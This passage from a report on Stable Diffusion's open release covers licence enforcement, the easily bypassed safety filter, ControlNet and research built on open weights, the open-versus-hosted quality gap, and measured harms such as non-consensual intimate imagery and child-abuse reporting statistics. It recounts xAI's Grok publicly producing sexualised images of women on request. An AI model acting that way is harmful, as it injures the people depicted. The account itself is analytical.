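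The closest case to licence enforcement that Gorwa and Veale found involved a voice model, not Stable Diffusion. In August 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which banned political activities. Hugging Face later said that the rights holder had asked for the removal, though Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials had applied pressure. So a licence can lead to a model's removal, but this model was probably satire.

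Developers have also often failed to pass the licence terms on, as they were required to. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. They found that 35.5% of the time a model went into an application, developers dropped the restrictive clauses and used a permissive licence instead. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports a similar drift between models and their modified versions, and Stable Diffusion's licence was among those that people tended to replace. Most of this is likely carelessness, but someone who receives the model at the end of such a chain may never learn that any restrictions existed.

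In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the licensing lawyer Kyle Mitchell questioned the licence's purpose, wondering whether developers wanted to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it".

### What safeguards of this kind can still do

Mitchell's question is fair, but a safeguard that fails against determined people can still work on others. A default filter keeps someone who typed an innocent prompt from seeing an explicit picture, and it may deter someone who is merely curious. Kamachee and colleagues argue in general that friction reduces harm even when it cannot prevent it. They don't extend this argument to the safeguards of 2022, which they considered no substantial barrier. This filter added little friction because users could bypass it with very little effort.

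The filter and the licence both work better on businesses than on individuals. Stability AI (2023) told Congress that developers build applications on its open models and that users reach the models through those hosted applications. A business that hosts an application can keep the filter on its own server, where customers cannot change it. It can also be identified and has a reason to avoid legal trouble, so it is more likely than an anonymous user to take the licence seriously.

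Hosting sites can also use the licence as grounds to restrict content. By August 2023, Hugging Face's content policy allowed the company to restrict anything that broke an "applicable License". The policy already covered sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, so the licence added little for the worst cases there. The licence would matter more on a site with weaker rules.

Other developers adopted the licence format. Gorwa and Veale cite a count in which OpenRAIL licences rose from 0.54% of Hugging Face's model pages in late September 2022 to 9.81% at the end of January 2023. By 2025, McDuff and colleagues found licences with use restrictions on 12.1% of licensed models there. Some of that growth must come from models derived from Stable Diffusion that carried over its licence terms, as required.

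Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators ban harmful uses directly than rely on private contract terms. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, however, relies partly on such terms. It obliges developers to require by contract that licensees keep a model's ability to label its output, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed that ability. A developer subject to that rule could hardly offer the irrevocable permission that came with Stable Diffusion.

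## What did people build with the weights, and did image generation stay open?

The open release of Stable Diffusion left its developers with little control over misuse, but it also let people build on the model without asking them. Programmers gave it new kinds of input, artists trained it on their own work, and researchers studied its internal workings. Some of these projects would have worked just as well on a hosted model, but others needed the weights.

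### ControlNet: steering with a sketch

A prompt is a poor way to specify where things go in an image. Someone who wants a dancer with one arm raised, to the left of a doorway, may have to reword the prompt many times. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, an added network that makes Stable Diffusion follow a picture as well as the prompt. The picture can be a scribble, an outline, a stick figure showing a pose, or a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is.

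The difficulty was a shortage of training examples. The largest datasets for tasks like pose have about 100,000 pictures, and LAION-5B has 50,000 times as many. Ordinary fine-tuning on so little data can damage a model's general ability, as DreamBooth's developers also found. ControlNet therefore freezes the original network and trains a copy of the U-Net's first half and middle. The copy receives the sketch, shrunk to the latent's 64 by 64 size, and the program adds the copy's output to the frozen network's. Because the copy starts with the original's weights, it doesn't have to learn about pictures from scratch.

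For one block F of the network, with input x, original weights Θ, copied weights Θ_c and sketch c, the output is:

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

Z₁ and Z₂ are "zero convolutions", simple layers whose weights all start at 0. At the first training step both output 0, so y equals F(x; Θ), the original network's output, and the untrained copy can't degrade the pictures.

A layer whose weights all start at zero can still learn. Suppose a layer computes w × x, with w = 0 and x = 2, and the output should have been higher. Raising w by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, so training raises w, and after one step w is no longer 0.

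For thousands of training steps, the network made good pictures that ignored the sketch. Then it suddenly began to follow the sketch, at step 6,133 in one run and usually before step 10,000. Training took about 23% more memory and 34% more time per step than training Stable Diffusion without ControlNet. For depth maps, a ControlNet trained on a single gaming card matched industrial models trained on large clusters. When people ranked the results of five methods from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), ControlNet averaged 4.22 for quality and 4.28 for faithfulness to the sketch. An earlier method scored at most 3.21 for quality and 3.28 for faithfulness, each at a different setting.

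Outsiders could not have built ControlNet on DALL-E 2, because they could not copy half of its network or add numbers to its layers while it ran. They would have had to wait for OpenAI to develop such a feature. With Stable Diffusion, other researchers could also improve on ControlNet. The survey *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one successor, ControlNet-XS, that uses far fewer weights and runs about twice as fast.

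### Research on private data and on the model itself

*Ultrasound Image Generation using Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how medical researchers used Stable Diffusion and ControlNet to produce artificial ultrasound scans. They guided the model with segmentation masks, which mark the structures in a scan, rather than with sketches, and could generate several different scans from the same mask. Because each artificial scan already has a matching mask, which an expert would normally have to spend time drawing, the scans could be useful for training diagnostic software.

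Doing this with a hosted model would have required the developer to agree to retrain its network on ultrasound and the researchers to hand over their scans. Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, made a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, his July 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. He said that a bank with an open model can train it without showing customers' data to another company, and can audit the result. Brooks also described researchers who used latent diffusion models to reconstruct what a person was looking at from a brain scan. Both medical projects are experiments, and neither is evidence that patients have benefited.

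Other researchers studied the model itself. A researcher can look for memorised training pictures by generating many pictures from each of a set of captions in the public dataset and comparing them with the originals. Ten million pictures would have cost about $120,000 at DreamStudio's 2022 price of 1.2 cents each, while a laboratory running the model on its own graphics cards pays mainly for electricity. The comparison also requires the training data, which OpenAI kept private for DALL-E 2.

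Researchers studying bias benefit from controlling the random starting noise. They can keep it fixed, change one word of the prompt, and see how that word alone affects the picture. If the model is hosted, its developer may replace it between two such tests.

Work on watermarking and concept erasure depends even more directly on the weights. Some watermarking methods change the decoder so that every picture carries a hidden mark, and concept erasure changes the denoising network so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. Researchers can develop and test these methods only if they can edit the weights. Rando and colleagues also needed the safety filter's files to reverse-engineer it.

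### Interfaces, styles and the number of users

Most people who ran the model at home used a graphical program such as ComfyUI, in which the user connects boxes that stand for the steps of generation. These programs made it easy to combine a base model with a ControlNet and several LoRA add-ons. Artists could train an add-on on their own drawings and keep both private. Zhang and colleagues note that before LoRA was common, two developers had changed the style of Stable Diffusion's pictures with a hypernetwork, a small network trained to influence the large one.

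Brooks's testimony quoted several designers. Stefania Bulbarella, who designs projections for Broadway shows, used the model to try out ideas in minutes and to make storyboards for colleagues. Andrew Kudless, an architect, valued the freedom to fine-tune it. Stability AI had gathered most of these comments in the days before the hearing, so they are evidence that such uses existed but little evidence of how common they were. Kudless's example is the stronger one for open weights, because Bulbarella could also have made her storyboards with a hosted model.

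The most quoted adoption figures also come from Stability AI. In late 2023, Brooks said in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that developers had downloaded the company's models more than 100 million times and that Stable Diffusion accounted for "up to 80 percent" of all AI-generated images.

The first figure covers all of the company's models, including those for language and sound. It also counts downloads, and one person or automated system can download a file many times. The second figure comes from an August 2023 estimate by the company Everypixel. It is rough because people who run a model at home leave no record of how many pictures they make.

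Hawkins and colleagues report that in early 2025, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL together had 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, more than 3 million of them for version 1.5. They also cite a count of over 100,000 fine-tuned variants on Civitai, including some for making deepfakes.

These numbers show that a model from October 2022 was still heavily used more than two years later, when much better ones were free to download. They don't measure economic or scientific value.

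### Stability AI moves on

Stable Diffusion 2.0 appeared in November 2022, about three months after the first public release. *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology* (Meyer, 2022) reports that it made larger and better pictures and could follow a depth map, but was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating named artists. It was also worse at producing sexual images, because Stability AI had filtered the training data. Some users accused the company of censorship.

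Those users could keep the old version. The testing firm Artificial Analysis shows people two pictures made from the same prompt, without naming the models, and turns their votes into scores. On its *Text to Image Leaderboard*, with entries up to September 2026, version 2.1 has 548 points and version 1.5 has 455, the lowest score of all 165 models. Yet version 1.5 was the more popular download in 2025. It needed little memory, and the add-ons people had made for it did not work with version 2. Its less strictly filtered training data probably mattered to some users as well.

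Stability AI itself became less open in 2024. *Image Generators in the Arena* describes an early ranking in which the company's new Stable Diffusion 3 won 67% of its matches, just behind the leader, Midjourney v6, with 71%. The large version of Stable Diffusion 3 was available only as a hosted service. The company published the weights of a smaller version in June 2024 and of a large model, version 3.5, in October. Version 3.5 came with a new licence that is free for individuals and small companies, but organisations with more than $1 million in annual revenue must pay. Stability AI has no newer image model on the leaderboard.

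By then Mostaque had left, amid reports of financial strain. In August 2026 the company raised $76 million from investors including Universal, Warner and Sony Music (Dina, 2026, *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*). Stability AI (2026) put its total funding "under new leadership" at $232 million. The round seems a doubtful sign of continued interest in open image models, although the news site gen-ai.news took it as one in *Stability AI, maker of image generator Stable Diffusion, raises $76 million* (2026). In its announcement, the company describes itself as a maker of products for professionals in music, games and entertainment, and its website offers a programming interface and a licence for businesses that want to run its models themselves. Its shareholders now include owners of large catalogues of copyrighted work, who have a reason to care what happens to a model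 after release.

### Flux and the Chinese models

Several of Stable Diffusion's developers, including Rombach, went on to start Black Forest Labs, a German company. It launched in August 2024 with $31 million in funding and a family of models called FLUX.1, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). It has since raised more than $450 million, and investors valued it at $3.25 billion in December 2025. Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft use its models in their products.

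Black Forest Labs was more selective than Stability AI had been in 2022. It sold the best version of FLUX.1, called [pro], as a hosted service, and published the weights of two weaker versions, [dev] and [schnell]. It has largely kept to this arrangement:

- In July 2026 it opened early access to its next family, described in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026).
- In early October it launched the full image model. gen-ai.news, in *Black Forest Labs launches Flux 3 Image with multi-step editing* (2026), expected open weights within weeks.
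- On 15 October it published the weights of a smaller relative, Klein, with 5.6 billion weights.
- On 3 December it introduced an improved full model, FLUX 3.1 Image, at 1.5 to 3 cents a picture.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) shows that much of the 2022 pattern survives. Klein's most compact version runs on gaming cards with 8 gigabytes of memory. ComfyUI and tools for training LoRA add-ons supported Klein from the first day. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), in contrast, offers companies licenses to run FLUX weights on their own machines. A licensed company can adapt the model privately, like the bank in Brooks's example, but hobbyists need a public download.

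Most of the other open image models now come from China. The leaderboard includes open-weight image models from 2026 by nine developers, not counting companies that modify other people's models. Six of the nine are Chinese: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Z AI, HiDream and InclusionAI. The others are Black Forest Labs, Nvidia and the Canadian company Ideogram.

Some of these models are too large for most home computers. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, which reached first place on a rival leaderboard in autumn 2025, has 80 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 160 gigabytes, about 20 times the memory of the graphics cards that can run Klein. Anyone may download the model, but few people can run it at home without compressing it heavily.

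### The gap between open and hosted models

On Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the best hosted model in September 2026 was OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5, with 1195 points. The best open one was Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, in 18th place with 1035. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by d points should win this share of votes:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At a lead of 160 points, voters would prefer the hosted model's picture about 72% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.72).

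The leaderboard also includes old models, rated on the same scale, so a rough history is possible.

| Date | Best hosted model | Best open model | Gap | Hosted model's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022 | DALL-E 2, 542 | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 455 | 87 | 62% |
| August 2024 | FLUX.1 [pro], 890 | FLUX.1 [dev], 841 | 49 | 57% |
| November 2025 | Google's Nano Banana Pro, 1100 | FLUX.2 [dev], 1000 | 100 | 64% |
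| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5, 1195 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1035 | 160 | 72% |

Open models came closest to hosted ones in August 2024, when one company made the leading model of each kind. They have fallen further behind since and trail by about ten months, based on the first hosted model on the list to score above Qwen-Image-2.1, which dates from November 2025.

These figures are approximate. The leaderboard omits some early rivals, such as Midjourney's 2022 versions, and scores shift as Artificial Analysis collects more votes or changes its method. OpenAI's previous model led Nvidia's open model by 109 points in a mid-2026 snapshot, but the gap is 178 points in the September table. The votes also measure only how much people like the pictures. Someone who needs a particular pose or character may get better results from a lower-rated model with the right add-on.

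Klein came out too late for the September table. In internal tests, Black Forest Labs rated it above Qwen-Image-2.1 and 91 points above its own earlier FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. Adding 91 to the earlier model's public leaderboard score of 941 gives 1032, almost the same as Qwen-Image-2.1's score. The internal and public scales may differ, but Klein probably hasn't closed much of the gap.

### Who keeps the best model hosted, and why

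No model in the first 17 places on the September leaderboard has open weights. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI hold most of those places. Several companies that publish weights also keep back something better:

| Developer | Best model without open weights | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, 1088 | Qwen-Image-2.1, 1035 |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.2 [flex], 1027 | FLUX.2 [dev], 1000 |
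| HiDream | HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, 1020 | HiDream-O1-Image, 979 |

Ideogram offered its earlier models only as a hosted service, then published the weights of version 4.0 in June 2026. By October, Black Forest Labs was listing Ideogram's version 4.5 among closed models. ByteDance has published some smaller image models but not its best. Its Seedream 5.5 ranked 11th on Arena, another voting site, in late November 2026, the highest of any Chinese image model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

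Black Forest Labs gives no reason for the split in its announcements, but prices on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard suggest one. When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can sell pictures from it for less. Black Forest Labs charges $12 for 1,000 pictures from its open model FLUX.2 [dev]. The cloud company fal charges $8 for a faster version, and voters rate the two almost equally, at 998 and 1000. Ideogram charges $100 for 1,000 pictures from version 4.0 at its highest quality, while fal's modified version costs $17.50 and scores 27 points lower. The developer may collect licence fees from such rivals, but it can no longer set the price. OpenAI can still set the price of GPT Image 2.5, which no other company has, and charges about $211 for 1,000 pictures.

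Safety may be another reason, but commercial interest is enough to explain both the pattern and why companies publish anything at all. An open model brings a newcomer users, free add-ons and attention from business customers. Nvidia has a different motive, because it sells the graphics cards that people need to run models themselves.

### A norm or a strategy?

Image generation stayed open even after its original backer, Stability AI, lost its founder and began to hold back its best model in 2024. Other companies took over within months, and by 2026 at least nine were publishing new weights.

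Open release is harder to call a norm, if a norm is something companies follow even when it hurts their business. In August 2022 Stability AI published the same model it was selling on DreamStudio. Alibaba and Black Forest Labs now publish a good model and keep a better one for paying customers. That looks like a strategy for companies trying to catch up, and any of them could stop publishing models once they have more to lose, as Ideogram seems to have done after a few months.

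The 2022 release made this strategy more attractive to later companies. Stability AI had to wait for users to write interfaces and training tools, whereas both were available for Klein at launch. Without that release, some company would probably still have published a capable image model eventually, but it might not have found so many people ready to use it. If all nine developers stopped publishing tomorrow, people would still have FLUX.2 [dev] and Qwen-Image-2.1 on their disks, and both score more than 500 points above Stable Diffusion 1.5.

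## How much harm followed, and how much of it is due to open weights?

Open weights let artists train Stable Diffusion on their own drawings, but they also let people train it on photographs of someone else. Kamachee and colleagues describe how, within months of the release, online communities formed to make and share non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), most of it showing women and girls. Nobody knows how many such images exist. Researchers and child-protection groups count what they can see, such as model variants on hosting sites and reports to hotlines, and their figures are easy to misread.

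### 35,000 models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues produced the best-known figures, from two different samples. The first was every model variant on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". These 34,439 variants were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In an initial check, variants with this tag were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, and their titles usually included the person's name. Four in five were LoRA add-ons.

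For the second sample, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in the name, dropped those that few people had downloaded, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of these depicted a woman. The widely quoted 96% therefore describes the smaller sample, but the larger one showed a similar pattern. Of its 100 most downloaded variants, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

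The label "celebrity" was applied loosely. More than 1,000 of the variants had tags linking their subjects to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Downloads were widely spread, with the 100 most popular variants accounting for only about a tenth of the total. Uploads were more concentrated. About 2,800 people had uploaded such a variant, and half of them had uploaded only one, while a single user had uploaded 975.

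Download counts don't measure use, since a person may download a file several times and never use it, or download it once and make thousands of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so they inferred the purpose of the variants from names, tags and descriptions. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants had the tag "sexy" and 0.2% had "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use. Many of the variants were probably meant for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), as the researchers conclude, but 15 million downloads cannot be converted into a number of sexual images or victims. The count also leaves out variants that people trained privately.

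### What people actually made

For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts for 41 days in early 2026 from a 4chan board where users ask for sexual images of a particular person and others make them. Their detection software identified 15,902 AI-made sexual images, as well as many videos. A commercial detector then estimated which model had produced each fully synthetic image. It attributed more than half of these images to two families of downloadable models, Stable Diffusion (42.4%) and Flux (15.3%).

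The detector identifies a model by traces in the picture, so it can make mistakes, and it cannot show whether someone ran the model at home or through a website. Cui and colleagues also left out about 2,400 images in which software had altered only part of a real photograph, because the detector often misclassified them as unaltered.

A study of a 4chan board found that 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The researchers interpret this as a shift toward targeting ordinary people. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a leading site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board had no such rule. The researchers' classifier was also right about celebrity status only 88% of the time on a test set of 100 images. Even without the comparison, it matters that most targets on a large,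 active board were private individuals, because current tools can work from one photograph and almost everyone has one online.

### Reports to the American hotline

The most quoted numbers on sexual images of children come from the CyberTipline, a US hotline run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) for reports of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and other exploitation. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports connected to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

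The last figure is almost meaningless as a measure of AI-generated abuse material. About 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon, which had scanned pictures from the public web before using them to train its models. None of the reports concerned AI-generated material. People at Amazon later reviewed the 1,098,047 matches and found that 99.6% were false alarms and only 4,376 were real abuse material. The company has retracted the rest.

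In July 2025 a New York Times headline described AI-generated abuse images as "flooding the internet", based on 485,000 reports in half a year. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. The figure was misunderstood because the form companies fill in had a single checkbox for generative AI. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies ticked it for very different things: a new AI-generated picture, a text request that a model refused, or a known abuse image in training data. The misunderstanding reached the US Senate and lasted six months, until two Bloomberg reporters found out what Amazon had been counting.

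NCMEC has since broken the 2025 total down:

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse material in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| A user engaging with or altering an abuse file through an AI tool, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| A connection with AI that the company did not explain | over 133,000 |
| A user uploading a file with a text prompt to try to generate abuse material | over 30,000 |
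| Suspected abuse material in other training data | over 12,000 |
| A user generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, for example through a chatbot | over 3,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts more than 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or trying to generate such material, which matches the sum of the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 in the table. About four-fifths of these reports concern people who put an existing abuse file into an AI tool. About 7,000 most clearly describe finished AI-generated material.

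Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is roughly 400,000, the figure that the research institute Childlight used in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) warns that these are tips, which do not correspond to separate victims or images. The growth since 2024 is also hard to calculate. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if most of them carried the AI label, the comparable figure for that year is closer to 36,000 than to 67,000.

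Two other NCMEC figures are more reliable because they come from its staff's own work. Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000 as such. The staff also know of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material from 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

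These figures are weak evidence about the effect of open weights. Companies file more than 99% of CyberTipline reports. A company that hosts a model can see what its users upload and request, and American law requires it to report abuse material that it becomes aware of. OpenAI alone filed about 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home sends nothing to any company and appears in the figures only after sharing a picture or getting caught some other way. Kamachee and colleagues cite the rise from 4,700 to 67,000 as part of the surge that followed the 2022 releases, but better reporting by hosted services could have produced much of that rise.

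### What British analysts found

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches for child abuse imagery online. Its totals are much smaller than NCMEC's, but they count only material its analysts have assessed. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, puts the latest count of still images at 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

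The growth rate depends on whether one counts individual images and videos or the reports that contain them. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025, an increase of 14% on the year before. For the same year, The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing such material, up from 193. Both can be right, because a report may contain a single picture or a large collection. Both rates measure how much the IWF found, not how much people produced.

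AI-generated images are also getting harder to detect. Analysts used to recognise many of them by an overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this sign was no longer reliable in 2025. Analysts may now mistake some generated images for photographs, so the true increase could be larger than the recorded one. Such mistakes may also lead police to spend time searching for a child who does not exist.

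In the first half of 2026, a British removal service received 420 reports from children who thought someone had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE cautions in *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* that some of these fakes may involve ordinary editing software rather than AI.

Most cases probably never reach a hotline. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a worldwide tally of nearly 90 schools and 600 affected students. Many of the surveyed students may have heard about the same victim, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

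### How to measure what open weights added

All these figures describe harm from AI image tools in general. The open release's contribution is the difference between that harm and the harm that would have occurred without the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this difference marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 1,000 abusive images in a month with an open model. If, without it, they would have made 300 of these with older software and 200 on a careless company's website, the release added 500.

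Their framework divides the comparison into six questions:

1. What exactly is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How much of this harm would occur without open models?
3. How well do existing defences deal with it?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to it?
5. How easily can society defend against the addition?
6. What remains uncertain, and what does the answer assume?

Kapoor and colleagues found that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was not good enough to answer these questions. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is better suited to study because the harm has already happened many times and people can examine the results.

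The threat here comes from people with no particular technical skill who make believable sexual pictures of adults without their consent, and from commercial operators who sell that service.

Some of the harm attributed to Stable Diffusion would have occurred anyway, because people were making fake sexual pictures of real people long before 2022. Skilled users could make them in Photoshop, and in 2017 a Reddit community began putting celebrities' faces on pornographic performers' bodies. It had more than 90,000 subscribers when Reddit banned it a few months later. By 2019 there was an app that "undressed" women in photographs, with more than 95,000 active users, according to Ding and colleagues.

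Photoshop, though, took time and experience, and face-swapping software required technical knowledge and produced results of varying quality. Kamachee and colleagues argue that before 2022 no available tool was at once easy, flexible and consistently realistic. Stable Diffusion was not easy to use at first either, and early misuse mostly involved celebrities. Methods for teaching the model a particular person's appearance followed, then simple interfaces, and then websites that did everything for the customer. Cui and colleagues cite prices as low as six cents a picture.

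In 2022 a victim could ask a website to remove a picture and, in some places, sue the person who shared it. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 now prohibits sharing such images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove one after a victim reports it. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws and found that nearly all target the individuals who make, request or spread the images, while only five explicitly cover technology companies.

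These laws apply whatever tool the offender used, which helps when nobody can tell which tool it was. But they work mainly after a picture exists, and victims can't report a picture they don't know about. The laws also help less when there are many more offenders, each with a private copy of the software.

Some evidence suggests that open models added to the harm. DALL-E 2, a hosted model, apparently never became a large source of NCII. The makers of the 4chan images could have used any tool, and they mostly chose models with public weights. The release of Flux was close to a natural experiment. When Black Forest Labs released it in August 2024, uploads of "Celebrity" variants to Civitai jumped, and by December 44.3% of the Flux add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues examined there depicted real people.

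People may have remade their old variants for a better model, in which case the jump reflects a change of tools more than an increase in victims. Replacement doesn't seem to fully explain why monthly uploads kept climbing after August, to almost 2,400 in December, but we can't be sure from upload counts alone.

The largest gap in the evidence is how many of the websites that "undress" people run on Stable Diffusion. The research firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. If most of them run on Stable Diffusion, the open release is responsible for far more harm than home users could cause. That is plausible, since anyone can put downloaded weights on a server and charge for access, and the resulting hosted service would exist only because the model was open. However, Ding and colleagues point out that the services do not name their models, and say they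 know of no study that has traced the connection.

Open weights make the added harm clearly harder to defend against, because copies survive a removal. Cui and colleagues examined 1,451 sexual variants that people had shared on the 4chan board or in its guides. Almost all were available from one archive. Of those, 63% had disappeared from Hugging Face or Civitai at least once, yet anyone could still download them from the archive. Removal still makes a variant harder to find for someone who doesn't know about the archive.

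How much harm an open release adds depends heavily on its date. In late 2022, no comparable hosted service allowed people to make abusive images of this kind, so the release of Stable Diffusion probably added a great deal of harm, though how much depends on how soon another developer would have published a similar model. By 2026, anyone who wants to make such images can already choose from several open models and thousands of variants. Another image model of similar quality and price therefore adds less harm than the first did, unless it makes the abuse markedly easier or more realistic, as Flux seems to have done.

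Critics of open release can reasonably reply that this reasoning excuses every developer except the first. If each company points to the models already available, the total risk keeps growing even though each company's contribution looks small. Marginal risk is a sound way to judge whether one release should go ahead, but it is less useful for judging an industry that has made a series of releases.

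### Grok: the same harm from a hosted model

Grok, a hosted model, failed badly in the winter of 2025 to 2026, although the comparison so far treats hosted models as the safer alternative. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, built into his social network X. In late December, users began replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok put them in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly in the same conversation. On 31 December Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Output then rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

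The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour from Grok over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days sexualised women, or about 8,300 an hour.

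The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at about 3 million in 11 days. According to The Decoder, the group used AI-assisted analysis on a sample of 20,000 images, found sexualised people in 12,995 of them (65%), and applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million. It also found 101 images that probably showed children, which implies about 23,000 overall.

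The estimates differ partly because "sexualised" has no fixed meaning. The counts include pictures of people in bikinis and transparent clothing as well as more explicit pictures. Newswav reports that the Center could not tell whether the people pictured had consented or whether the original photographs were already sexual, so the 3 million images are not 3 million cases of NCII. Even if only a small fraction were, Grok would have produced more NCII in a few days than Cui and colleagues found on 4chan in six weeks.

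TechSpot reports that the other leading websites for such content averaged 79 similar images an hour combined, about one eighty-fifth of Grok's output. The comparison may overstate how much worse Grok is than the tools built on open models, because it covers only pictures on public websites. Oh could count Grok's pictures because they appeared on X, but nobody can count those that people make at home.

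The episode shows that hosting a model does not prevent abuse if the developer barely uses the control that hosting gives it. In some ways hosting made the abuse worse. Grok was free, needed no special hardware or skill, and was available to millions of people who would never have installed a model. As researchers told Fortune (2026), it also had a built-in distribution system. A picture made at home harms its subject when someone shares it or she learns of it, but Grok published each one under the victim's own post.

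xAI could change Grok's behaviour for everyone. On 8 January 2026 X began to restrict the image feature, and it tightened the restrictions the following week after several governments opened investigations. Grok then did not respond to most requests on X to put women in bikinis, though it still made pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the service but restored access within weeks, Malaysia after X announced more safeguards. In April NBC News reported that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

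No government or app store could have forced a similar change on the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 already on people's disks.

xAI left the remedy incomplete. Its January restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could keep making sexual images in private, and people were still creating sexual deepfakes with Grok in June. A company that hosts its model can apply a remedy, but a reluctant one may do little more than move the problem out of public view unless somebody forces or persuades it to do more.

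### Political fakes

Realistic political fakes became easy to make, but their effect on elections seems to have been much smaller than the warnings in 2022 suggested. Many people at the time, including Representative Eshoo, expected propaganda to be among the main dangers.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is the best-known review of AI use in the 2024 elections. It examines 78 political uses of AI from around the world, including audio and video, that Wired magazine had collected. Half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI, for example by editing a video or putting a false caption on a real photograph. In terms of marginal risk, AI had added little, because a shortage of convincing pictures had never held political liars back. The collection covers only uses that journalists noticed, and it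 cannot show whether a fake changed anybody's vote.

Later images from Grok, which let users depict politicians freely, give a rough indication of how political misuse compares with sexual misuse. AI Forensics analysed about 20,000 of these images in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and found public figures in 6%. About a third of those figures were political, so politicians appeared in roughly 2% of the images, while 53% showed people in minimal clothing. The group also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda, so political misuse did occur, but it was far less common than sexual misuse.

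The two kinds of misuse overlap. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, found tens of thousands of AI-generated sexual images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. Ding and colleagues describe how victims of such images withdraw from online spaces for fear of harassment, but a politician can hardly do that without giving up part of her job.

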